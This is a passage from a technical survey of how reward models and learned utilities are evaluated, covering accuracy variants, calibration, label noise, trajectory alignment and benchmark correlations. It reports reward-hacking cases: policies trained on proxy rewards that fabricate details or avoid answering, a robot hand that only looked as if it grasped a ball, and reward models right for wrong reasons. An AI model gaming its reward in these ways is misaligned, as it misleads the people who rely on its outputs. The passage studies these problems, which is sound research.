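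The formula has a weakness when the test responses don't come from the language model itself. A reward model that scores all of them below the language model's own responses passes every example, regardless of how it ranks them. The reward model also passes if it wrongly gives an excellent response a low score, as long as the worse responses score low too, even though training would then discourage the excellent response.

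To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on each of 13 published reward models, three times each, treating another published reward model as the truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually led to a smaller loss. The pattern also held when a different reward model stood in for the truth and when a GPT model judged the responses. Another variant of the measure gave less weight to responses that the language model was unlikely to produce, but it didn't consistently help.

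However, no version of accuracy had a Spearman correlation above 0.4 with the gain, and some correlations were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the results for any one language model are weak evidence even of a positive relationship. The improvement is more credible because it appeared across several models and settings.

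These correlations are well below the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO. The choice of reward models probably explains much of the difference. Wen and colleagues' ten models shared their training data and differed in random noise, while the 13 published models came from different developers with different data and so had different systematic errors. Choosing among the published models is closer to the choice a developer faces. Shang and colleagues suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the true reward for any accuracy measure to predict training well.

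### Equal accuracy, opposite faults

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, removed differences in accuracy. They built one reward model from Qwen, a family of open language models, and another from Llama. They trained both on comparisons from the same pool, giving the stronger Qwen model less data so that each reached an accuracy of 79.8%. The average of two larger reward models served as the truth. They then trained a Qwen and a Llama language model on each reward model and asked these language models about ordinary facts and about made-up things, such as studies and towns.

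| Language model | Reward model used | Invents details about things that don't exist | Leaves factual questions unanswered | Share of reward gain that was not real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none (before training) | 83% | 10% | – |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 43% |
| Llama | none (before training) | 95% | 21% | – |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 61% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 66% |

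The last column shows how much of the rise in the reward model's score had no matching rise in the stand-in truth's score. Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen one gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, so language models trained on it invented details. The Llama one gave higher scores to answers that looked careful, so language models trained on it explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it.

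Accuracy could not have revealed this difference, and the gap between the two scores barely does. One reward model led the Qwen language model to make things up and the other led it to avoid answering, yet the share of the gain that was not real was almost the same with both, so a developer who cares which happens has to look at the responses.

### Forecasts from the policy's own responses

Accuracy and reward variance each miss something that the other captures. A covariance combines them. For a small step of training, the change in average true reward is roughly proportional to the covariance between the true reward u and the learned reward $\hat u$ over the policy's own responses to each prompt:

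$$\mathrm{Cov}(u, \hat u) = r\,\sigma_u\,\sigma_{\hat u}.$$

Here r is their Pearson correlation, $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and $\sigma_{\hat u}$ is the square root of the reward variance. If the correlation or the reward variance is close to zero, the true reward hardly rises. This would explain why an average of accuracy and reward variance predicted Razin and colleagues' results better than either alone.

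Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, used the covariance to predict what happens when a developer edits a reward model partway through training. They made eight edited versions that raised or lowered the reward for features such as headings, lists and closing summaries. For each version, they calculated the covariance between the stand-in truth and the change in reward, using responses sampled before the edit took effect. They fixed all their forecasts before carrying out 54 training runs from six starting policies. They set aside two of the edits because response length grew out of control.

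Over the first 30 steps, the forecasts ranked the edits by their effect on true reward with a Spearman correlation of 0.89, and by their effect on the gap between the learned and true rewards with a correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of these edits had reversed, although three more realistic upgrades to the reward model kept their order. The covariance describes the policy's current responses, which change during training. When Wang and colleagues recalculated it at a later checkpoint, it had sometimes changed sign.

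Whether the reward variance belongs in a forecast depends on how one measures the amount of optimisation. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D from the starting policy, instead of by training time. For small D, the gain in true quality is about

$$A\sqrt{D} + B\,D, \qquad A = \sqrt2\; r\,\sigma_u.$$

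The main term no longer depends on the spread of the learned reward. Low reward variance slows training, but it doesn't reduce how much the policy gains by moving a given distance from its starting point. Correlation is therefore the relevant measure when a developer limits how far the policy may move, and covariance is the relevant one when the developer limits training time. This fits Razin and colleagues' results, in which policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward with less divergence, even when training took longer.

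The second coefficient corrects for curvature. If z is the learned reward in standard deviations from its average,

$$B = \mathbb{E}\big[(u-\bar u)z^2\big] - \tfrac23\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u-\bar u)z\big]\,\mathbb{E}[z^3].$$

A negative B means that the gain starts to level off. Two learned rewards with the same correlation can therefore have different gain curves. But B won't reveal a rare, large error. In the example with 1,000 options, one of them bad, A is 1.40 and B is −0.08, so at D = 0.1 the correction lowers the forecast by only 2%.

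Choi and colleagues also tested human ratings in place of the reward model that stood in for the truth. They used collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. One person's or a language model's ratings served as the learned reward, and the average of the other human ratings served as the truth. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. Their predictions had smaller errors than predictions from A alone, and about the same errors as predictions from more flexible curve-fitting methods.

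They checked values of the divergence D only up to 0.10, which is very weak optimisation. Best-of-2 sampling has a divergence of 0.19, and Gao and colleagues went up to about 10. In an actual training run scored by a reward model, the gain was only about half what ideal reweighting would have given at the same divergence.

### What a stand-in truth cannot show about people

People sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from positive human feedback to look as though it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. This kind of error can't occur when one reward model both labels the data and scores the results, because the experiment treats that model's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues call the absence of this error the main limitation of their design. It means that experiments with a stand-in can underestimate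 the loss from training on real people's choices.

Reward models also tend to make similar mistakes. If the stand-in and the learned model both overrate confident answers, a policy that becomes more confident appears to improve. In the experiment on invented details, the two models that together served as the truth agreed on 91% of test pairs. Three AI judges from other model families agreed with them on 85% to 87%. Shared errors may explain some of the difference, and this comparison can't rule out errors that all AI models share.

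As in other simulations, the feedback is also cleaner than feedback from people. The labels in Gao and colleagues' experiment contained no mistakes, and in most of the other experiments any mistakes were random.

Nearly all these experiments also average the stand-in's scores over prompts, although comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't determine how much an improvement on one prompt is worth relative to another. A language model's average score can therefore rise while the model gets worse by the standards of someone who cares more about, say, medical answers.

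A fall in the stand-in's score is not conclusive either. In one run from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a language model's rating from the judge used to train it rose from 1,808 to 1,972 over 140 steps, while its rating from the stand-in fell from 803 to 502. The paper describes this only as a divergence between two judges, because no people had assessed whether the responses got worse.

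## Testing learned utilities on people's held-out choices

With real people, researchers usually keep some choices out of training and check how well the learned utility predicts them, instead of calculating regret. This tests the function against human judgment, which experiments that use a stand-in for the true utility can't do. But a learned utility can predict these choices as well as possible and still be far from the true one.

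### Three ways to score the predictions

Pairwise accuracy is now the share of held-out choices in which the learned utility ranks the chosen option higher.

Log-likelihood also accounts for the model's confidence. It is usually reported as log loss, which is the Bradley–Terry training loss calculated on held-out choices, so lower is better. A choice that the model gave a 60% probability adds 0.5 to the total before averaging, and one that it gave a 1% probability adds 4.6.

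If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the choices that it predicts with 70% probability go the predicted way. The expected calibration error sorts the N predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert f_b - p_b\rvert,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin b, $p_b$ is their average and $f_b$ is the observed frequency.

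Suppose the flat-hunter chooses between pairs of flats exactly as the Bradley–Terry model says, and each of the ten pairs comes up equally often. With unlimited held-out choices, the learned functions from the first example would get these scores:

| Function | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | 90.7% | 0.213 | 0 |
| True utility, doubled | 90.7% | 0.252 | 0.055 |
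| X (swaps the two good flats) | 86.1% | 0.259 | 0.046 |
| Y (reverses the three poor flats) | 73.9% | 0.458 | 0.169 |
| W (right order, wrong sizes) | 90.7% | 0.592 | 0.236 |
| All flats equal | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |

Accuracy can't distinguish W from the true utility function. W has a higher log loss than X or Y because it predicts that A will almost certainly beat B, which happens only 73% of the time, and that B has little more than an even chance of beating C, which almost always happens. On average, no prediction has a lower log loss than the true probabilities, so log loss rewards getting the sizes of utility differences right.

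It also penalises a wrong scale, even though doubling every utility changes no decision. Fitting a single multiplier on separate choices before scoring would correct the doubled function but not W, because the differences between W's utilities are in the wrong proportions.

However, log loss is barely affected by errors in large utility differences, for the same reason that these differences are hard to learn. Raising the utilities of both good flats by 2 would widen the gap between good and poor flats from 7 to 9, but would increase the log loss by only 0.0002. A held-out test of ordinary size would miss this error, even though the error could change whether a gamble looks worth taking.

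### How label noise limits accuracy

Even the true utility gets only 90.7% in the table, because the flat-hunter sometimes chooses the worse flat. Suppose each recorded choice, or label, matches the person's true preference with probability q, and the learned utility is right with probability a. If their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q).$$

The second term covers the pairs where both are wrong and therefore agree. If the labels are right 75% of the time and the model 90% of the time, the measured accuracy is 67.5% + 2.5% = 70%. A perfect model would get 75%, so this one is only 5 points below the maximum. These labels also halve the differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 5.

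The ceiling on accuracy can be even lower. In one experiment, Aouad and colleagues drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley–Terry model based on their stand-in truth, and 33.6% of the labels contradicted it, so the stand-in itself would have been only 66.4% accurate on them.

Asking several people about each pair raises the ceiling. If five labelers are each right 75% of the time, independently, their majority is right 90% of the time, and the model in the example would score 82%. We can estimate q from how often two labelers agree, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². At q = 75%, that is 62.5%. The 67% agreement in the willingness-to-pay study would imply that its labels were right about 79% of the time, if the labelers shared the same true preferences.

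Correlations with human ratings have a similar ceiling, the square root of the ratings' reliability. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) used people's ratings of how safe streets looked in images. People disagreed so much that a single rating had a reliability of only 0.138. Averaging about 7.4 ratings per image raised the reliability to 0.54 and the ceiling to 0.737. The model's correlation of 0.262 was therefore about 35% of the ceiling.

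The accuracy formula depends heavily on the model's errors being independent of the label errors, and they often aren't. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with labels that are always right, and half are so hard that the labels are no better than coin flips. The labels are then right 75% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 75% against these labels if all its mistakes are on hard pairs, the same as a perfect model, but 65% if they are all on easy pairs.

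A model can even exceed the ceiling by learning the labelers' mistakes. If people choose the worse answer 25% of the time because it is longer, a model that reproduces every one of their choices scores 100% but is right only 75% of the time. A high score on held-out choices can't distinguish this model from a good one, because the held-out choices contain the same mistakes as the training data.

### What calibration error can hide

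The last row of the table shows the main weakness of calibration error. A function that gives all five flats the same utility predicts 50% for every pair. If each pair counts once in each order, the observed frequency is also 50%, so the calibration error is 0. A model that predicts 75% for both obvious choices and coin flips is also perfectly calibrated if the two are equally common. Calibration error should therefore be read alongside accuracy or log loss.

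Counting each pair in both orders matters because preference datasets usually list the chosen response first. Otherwise, the first response would win 100% of the time in every bin, and a well-calibrated model would look underconfident. *RewardUQ* (2026) adds a reversed copy of each pair for this reason. The reward models it examined most closely had calibration errors below 0.1, but the smaller models' predictions clustered around 50%, where a low error is easy to get.

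The number of bins also affects the measured error, and a developer can reduce the error without improving the reward model's ranking. *WildReward* (2026) reports an error of only 2.76% after fitting a logistic curve that converts score differences into probabilities. It fitted the curve on half of a benchmark and tested it on the other half. This is a fair test of the probabilities, but they depend on the curve as well as the model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that training on graded labels, which record how strongly someone prefers a response, can also improve calibration.

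In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) compared calibration with accuracy across the Bradley–Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. In the five categories they used, each prompt has four responses, one of them correct. They turned each model's four scores into probabilities of being the best response and calculated the calibration error with ten bins. Models with lower errors tended to have higher benchmark scores, but the two rankings did not match exactly. The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in the last two categories a small slip can make a response completely wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness.

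This is weaker evidence about human choices than it may seem. Each prompt has one correct response, so the test measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is correct, rather than how often people choose each response. A model that gave all four responses the same score would again have an error of 0, with an accuracy of 25%. The published formula also divides each raw score by the sum of the four, whereas Bradley–Terry scores need to be exponentiated first. If the errors were calculated this way, they wouldn't describe the probabilities the models were trained to predict.

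A learned utility can be calibrated on pairs of options but not on larger sets. An example adapted from Thies and colleagues has three options. A third of people rank them 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 3, 2, 1, and the rest are spread evenly over the other four orders. Every pair then splits 50–50, so a learned utility that rates all three equally is perfectly calibrated on pairs. It predicts that each option will be the favourite of a third of people, but only a sixth prefer option 2 to both others.

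Real rankings of political parties and films gave a similar result. Separate classifiers for each pair were the best calibrated on pairs, but combining their predictions into one set of utilities made the calibration poor.

Calibration error becomes less informative as rankings get longer, and eventually stops being useful. Five options can be ranked in 120 ways and 15 films in more than a trillion, so nearly every predicted probability is tiny, and so is its gap from the observed frequency. Thies and colleagues found errors close to 0 for the film rankings almost regardless of how good the predictions were. They suggest starting with pairs, or measuring relative rather than absolute differences.

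Calibration still matters for forecasting what people will choose, but it was almost useless for predicting regret in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

### Predicting choices is easier than recovering the utility

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study prediction and recovery separately. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Prediction succeeds if the learned and true utilities rarely rank the options differently in new pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs. Recovery succeeds if the learned weights are close to the true ones. Learning is efficient if the number of comparisons needed grows no faster than some power of the number of features and of the precision required.

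| Goal | Pairs | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Any distribution | No mistakes | Efficient |
| Prediction | Any distribution | Noisy, as in Bradley–Terry | No method is efficient for every distribution |
| Prediction | Well spread out | Noisy, as in Bradley–Terry | Efficient |
| Recovery | Any distribution | No mistakes | Sometimes impossible |
| Recovery | Varied in every direction | Noisy, with a known form such as Bradley–Terry | Efficient |
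| Recovery | Chosen by the learner | With or without noise | Efficient |

Noise makes prediction hard when pairs are nearly tied, because each answer is then close to a coin flip. To rule this out, the "well spread out" condition requires, roughly, that pairs don't cluster near ties and that extreme pairs are rare.

Recovery can fail even with unlimited, error-free answers. Suppose the earlier flat-hunter puts a weight of w on size and 1 − w on location, and one flat in every pair is both larger and more central. They always choose that flat, whatever w is, so a learned utility with w = 0.9 predicts every held-out choice correctly even if the true weight is 0.1. But it would rank a large flat far from the centre (10 for size, 0 for location) above a small central one (0 and 10). With a true weight of 0.1, the large flat is worth 1 to the flat-hunter and the central one is worth 9, so choosing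 by the learned utility gives a regret of 8 despite its 100% accuracy on held-out choices.

Noise of a known form can solve this problem. If one flat is 2 points better on size and 1 point better on location, its advantage is 2w + (1 − w) = 1 + w. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the flat-hunter chooses it 73% of the time if w = 0 and 88% of the time if w = 1, so the learner can estimate w from how often they choose it. Ge and colleagues extend an earlier proof of this kind from Bradley–Terry to a wider class of noise models. But the learner has to know the form of the noise and, in this example, its size. If the person chose more consistently than the learner assumes, the estimate of w would be too high.

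Choosing the questions is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the frequencies having a particular form. If answers are error-free, the learner can offer trade-offs that each halve the remaining range of w, so ten questions narrow it to about a thousandth of its original range. If answers are noisy, the learner has to repeat questions many times, since the most informative ones are near-ties. The number of repeats grows with 1/(p − ½)², where p is the chance of choosing the better option, and this is already 1,600 when p is 52.5%. The learner must also be able to construct an option with almost any combination of features, which is easier for imaginary flats than for essays.

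### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Hand-written reward functions don't come with predicted choice probabilities, so log loss and calibration don't directly apply. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose comparing the order in which a person ranks an agent's trajectories with the order of the trajectories' total discounted rewards. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a version of tau that allows for ties:

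$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs tied only by the reward function, and $Y_0$ counts pairs tied only by the person. Pairs tied by both don't count. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

Their example is a self-driving car. A reward function gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option, a risky trip with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, averages 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings match on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the reward function had scored the risky trip and staying parked equally, there would be five matches and one tie,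 for a coefficient of 5/√30 = 0.91. A tie therefore lowers the coefficient less than a reversal does. A reward function that ties every pair has no coefficient, because the formula divides 0 by 0.

The reward function ranks the three certain outcomes correctly, so the coefficient would be 1 without the risky trip. But it values a crash too highly. The person's preference for staying parked shows that a crash should be worth less than −90. An ordinal measure can therefore detect errors in cardinal information if the person ranks lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would lead us to expect.

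Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Neither does potential shaping, provided the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. The coefficient does depend on which trajectories the person ranks. If they all come from one part of the environment, it won't reflect errors elsewhere, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting trajectories from agents trained on different rewards.

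The coefficient also needs enough data. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested whether it could predict which trained racing-game agents an evaluator would prefer. With up to 400 recorded preferences available, the coefficient was reliable only when it used more than a certain number of them. The main experiments collected only 10 preferences in each of at most four rounds, which was probably too few for the coefficient to help.

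### Two studies with practitioners

The 2025 paper tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners worked on a small grid game in which an agent has to avoid hunger but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. In each round they saw two reward functions and a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, and tried to choose the reward function that better matched the expert's preferences.

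| Information shown | Chose the reward that trained better agents | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Both improvements were statistically significant. However, the researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the game's own score, the time an agent spent without hunger, rather than from a person's judgments. They then used the same score to decide which reward function was better. The study shows that practitioners find it hard to read a reward function and that a summary number helps, but not that a coefficient based on a real person's rankings would predict success equally well.

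Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder task and used human judgments. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs. All of them could see the total reward their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

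Agents trained on the final reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% in the group without it (p = 0.042, one-sided). Participants with the coefficient also reported about 30% less workload, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

With groups this small, a single person can change the result. The group without the coefficient had a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20. For five success rates between 0 and 1, that is possible only if one participant's reward function succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more participant's reward function had succeeded as often as the first, the group's mean would have roughly doubled.

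The second paper also trains reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. In three simulated control tasks, this method did as well as or better than ordinary Bradley–Terry training. A badly wrong label has limited influence on it, whereas the label's influence on log loss keeps growing with the model's confidence. But in the limit where the smooth version equals the coefficient, every reward function that orders all the training pairs correctly scores equally well, so the method loses the information about the size of reward differences that log loss captures.

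### Unasked questions and unequal mistakes

Held-out choices usually come from the same collection as the training data, so they test the learned utility only on similar options. Training a policy on that utility, or using it to search through many responses, produces options that nobody compared. In the example of 1,000 options with one badly overrated, a test on 500 random pairs has a 61% chance of revealing no mistakes in the learned utility, even with perfect labels. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, one or two extra mistakes would be impossible to notice.

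The choices also don't show how serious a mistake is unless someone records how much each choice matters, as in the willingness-to-pay study. Log loss weights mistakes by the model's confidence, not by their importance.

The utility function that best predicts someone's choices can rank options in the wrong order. This can happen when the person usually chooses one option but has a much stronger preference for the other on the remaining occasions. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a general proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues. They proved that when preferences depend on something the learner can't observe and all pairs are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their average chance of winning, not by their expected utility. Testing on more held-out choices of the same kind would not reveal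 the error, because those choices would fit the wrong ranking too.

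## Whether benchmark scores predict how trained models perform

Developers rarely have time to train a language model on every reward model they could use, so they usually compare published reward models by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with responses already marked as better or worse. Several teams have checked whether these scores predict results. They score a collection of reward models on the benchmark, use each one to choose responses or to train a language model, and measure the quality of the resulting responses. They then correlate benchmark scores with response quality, treating each reward model as one data point.

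The main correlations in these studies range from 0.26 to 0.98. Benchmark scores seem to predict best-of-n results fairly well. It is much less clear whether they predict the results of training, and most of the studies include too few reward models to settle the question.

### Choosing among responses

The largest study is *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025). Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with four responses, on factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and three other areas. They also used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each question on seven other tests. An early version of Tulu 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, generated the responses. The reward models' benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average results on those tests.

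*ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) found something similar for tool calls, the instructions a language model uses to operate other software. Its benchmark contains 1,500 pairs of correct and incorrect calls, which often differ in a single value. The paper tested 11 reward models with six language models on five sets of tasks, with each reward model choosing the best of 32 responses. The correlation between benchmark scores and task performance averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.94 depending on the language model.

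The same team used one of its reward models to filter training data. A language model trained on the top-scored half of 16,000 examples averaged 62.5% on six tests, compared with 61.0% for one trained on all 16,000 and 58.4% for one trained on a random half. Filtering can therefore work, but because the experiment used only one reward model, it can't show whether reward models with higher benchmark scores filter better.

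*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that browse websites, plan trips or act in simulated homes. Each of its 1,136 test items compares a better and a worse response at a single step of a task. The paper reports a correlation of 0.98, apparently from only five models, between benchmark scores and performance when a reward model guides an agent's search for its next action.

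We would expect high correlations here, because the benchmark and the use are nearly the same task. The benchmark involves picking the best of two or four existing responses, and the use involves picking the best of 16 or 32. The result still depends on the language model that writes the responses. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger language models, but these answered so many questions correctly that the choice of response made little difference, and the results on different tests stopped correlating with one another. The figure of 0.87 therefore applies to a language model that often answers incorrectly.

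### When the reward model trains the policy

Malik and colleagues also trained Tulu with PPO on each of 17 reward models. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Result after PPO | Result with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Same, but trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
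| Built on Tulu, unfamiliar prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |
| Built on another language model | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable with each other.)

The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and the best results with best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tulu comes from the same base model, but a different team trained it from there, and even this difference removed most of the gain. The two reward models in the third row were trained on a dataset with different prompts from those in the PPO run, which also reduced the gain, though by less.

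It is unclear why lineage matters. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, but they didn't show that this causes the poor results. Alternatively, a mismatched reward model may give the policy's responses nearly equal scores, which would slow training. The evidence for the effect comes from only three reward models and one policy.

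Among the nine well-matched reward models, the benchmark score made no visible difference to how the trained policies performed. The scores differed by up to 19 points, but the policies all finished within 1.2 points of one another. The benchmark did identify the reward models with reversed labels, which were much worse. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of using the published reward model.

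### Which measures predicted human votes

Test scores are an indirect way to judge a policy whose purpose is to satisfy people. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes instead. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different reward model. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and DPO trained its copy to prefer the top-scored response to a randomly chosen one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies and three unaltered models, without knowing which model wrote which response.

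The Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark has 12 metrics and 12 domains. Seven metrics use 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes on responses from 20 language models, with the votes divided into seven categories by prompt. The other five use 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, with 32 responses to each prompt.

Plain pairwise accuracy on the earlier votes was the best predictor, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. Judging each reward model by its weakest categories of prompt raised this to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weakness during training. Accuracy on checkable answers was a poorer predictor. Scores on the original RewardBench, the predecessor of Malik and colleagues' benchmark, correlated negatively with the votes.

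Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau had correlations near zero, but this is weak evidence about rank agreement between utility functions. Frick and colleagues used them to compare two rankings of the 20 language models, one from the reward model's scores and one from the votes. A reward model can rank the language models correctly while misjudging many individual responses, because its mistakes may cancel out over thousands of prompts.

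The evidence for accuracy's lead is not very strong. The study calculated dozens of correlations from the same nine reward models, and the highest of many noisy figures is usually too high. The conditions also favored the benchmark, because its votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. The nine policies were also hard to tell apart. The best was rated 1216 and the worst 1172, each give or take about 10 points. On the site's usual scale, a 44-point difference means the best policy would win about 56% of comparisons with the worst.

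Later results with the same votes vary widely. Malik and colleagues measured the accuracy of their 17 reward models on these votes. Their published figures give a correlation of 0.89 between accuracy and the results of PPO, but the correlation is −0.29 without the three reward models trained on reversed labels.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing a response. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) shows that these reward models often choose correctly for a bad reason. In one example, someone says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model picks the sympathetic reply, which is the better one, but only because it contains a bulleted list. A policy trained on that reward model might learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

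Lai and colleagues' fidelity score is the share of test pairs for which the reward model makes the right choice and gives a reason that matches a reference. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references and judged which reasons matched. Lai and colleagues then used several reward models to train a Qwen language model with PPO, and averaged the results on eight tests. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, ordinary accuracy correlated with those results at 0.37, and the fidelity score at 0.95. On Frick and colleagues' votes, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.96.

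The study probably used seven reward models, because the published results for seven models reproduce both HelpSteer3 correlations. The difference between the accuracy and fidelity correlations depends mainly on one model, RRM-32B. It was about as accurate as another reward model, Qwen3-14B (74.7% against 74.1%), but 59% of its correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The policy trained on RRM-32B got worse, while the one trained on Qwen3-14B kept improving. Without RRM-32B, the correlations would be about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity.

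So the study provides one clear case in which a reward model's reasons showed signs of a problem that its accuracy didn't. It is weaker evidence that accuracy is generally a poor predictor. Two of the seven reward models had also been rewarded in training for matching Gemini's reasons, so a high fidelity score may partly reflect other benefits of that training. The fidelity score can't be used for ordinary reward models, which output only a number.

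### How uncertain the correlations are

A correlation from a few reward models can be far from the one that a larger collection would give. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to transform the correlation r into

$$z = \frac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for n reward models. For a correlation of 0.98, z is 2.30. With five models the standard error is 0.71, so the 95% interval for z runs from 2.30 − 1.39 = 0.91 to 2.30 + 1.39 = 3.68. Converting these limits back gives correlations of 0.72 and 0.999. The agent benchmark may therefore predict no better than the benchmarks with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87.

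The problem is more serious for weak correlations. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which both responses to a prompt are good but only one covers what a particular user wanted. They claim it has a "significantly higher correlation" with later performance than two earlier benchmarks. Across six reward models, Spearman's rho was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for the earlier benchmarks. If the new benchmark's top two reward models had swapped places, the 0.26 would have been 0.03.

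Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by noting that each reward model judged roughly a thousand pairs in each subject area, so its accuracy is uncertain by only about 3 percentage points. Adding more test pairs would reduce that uncertainty further, but the correlation for a different six reward models would still be unknown.

| Study | Use of the reward models | Number | Correlation | 95% interval |
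|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| Frick and colleagues, accuracy | DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Lai and colleagues, accuracy | PPO | probably 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Lai and colleagues, fidelity | PPO | probably 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | best-of-32 | 11 | 0.84 (average) | 0.48 to 0.96 |
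| Men and colleagues | guided search | apparently 5 | 0.98 | 0.72 to 0.999 |
| Ma and colleagues | best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 (Spearman) | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues | PPO | 6 | 0.37 (Spearman) | −0.63 to 0.91 |

Most of these intervals overlap, so sampling error alone could explain much of the apparent disagreement between the studies. The intervals are rough, especially those for five or six models. They are probably also too narrow, because they are based on the assumption that the reward models are independent draws from the ones a developer might consider. But Malik and colleagues' 113 reward models include some that they trained themselves from a few language models and two datasets, and these are likely to resemble one another.

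### The range of quality

A correlation also depends on how much the reward models differ. Suppose that results rise in a straight line with benchmark scores, with the same scatter everywhere, and that the correlation is r over a wide range of reward models. Among reward models whose scores have only k times as large a standard deviation, the correlation is

$$\frac{rk}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2k^2}}.$$

If r is 0.9 and k is one third, this is 0.57. The benchmark predicts each result as precisely as before, but the results vary less.

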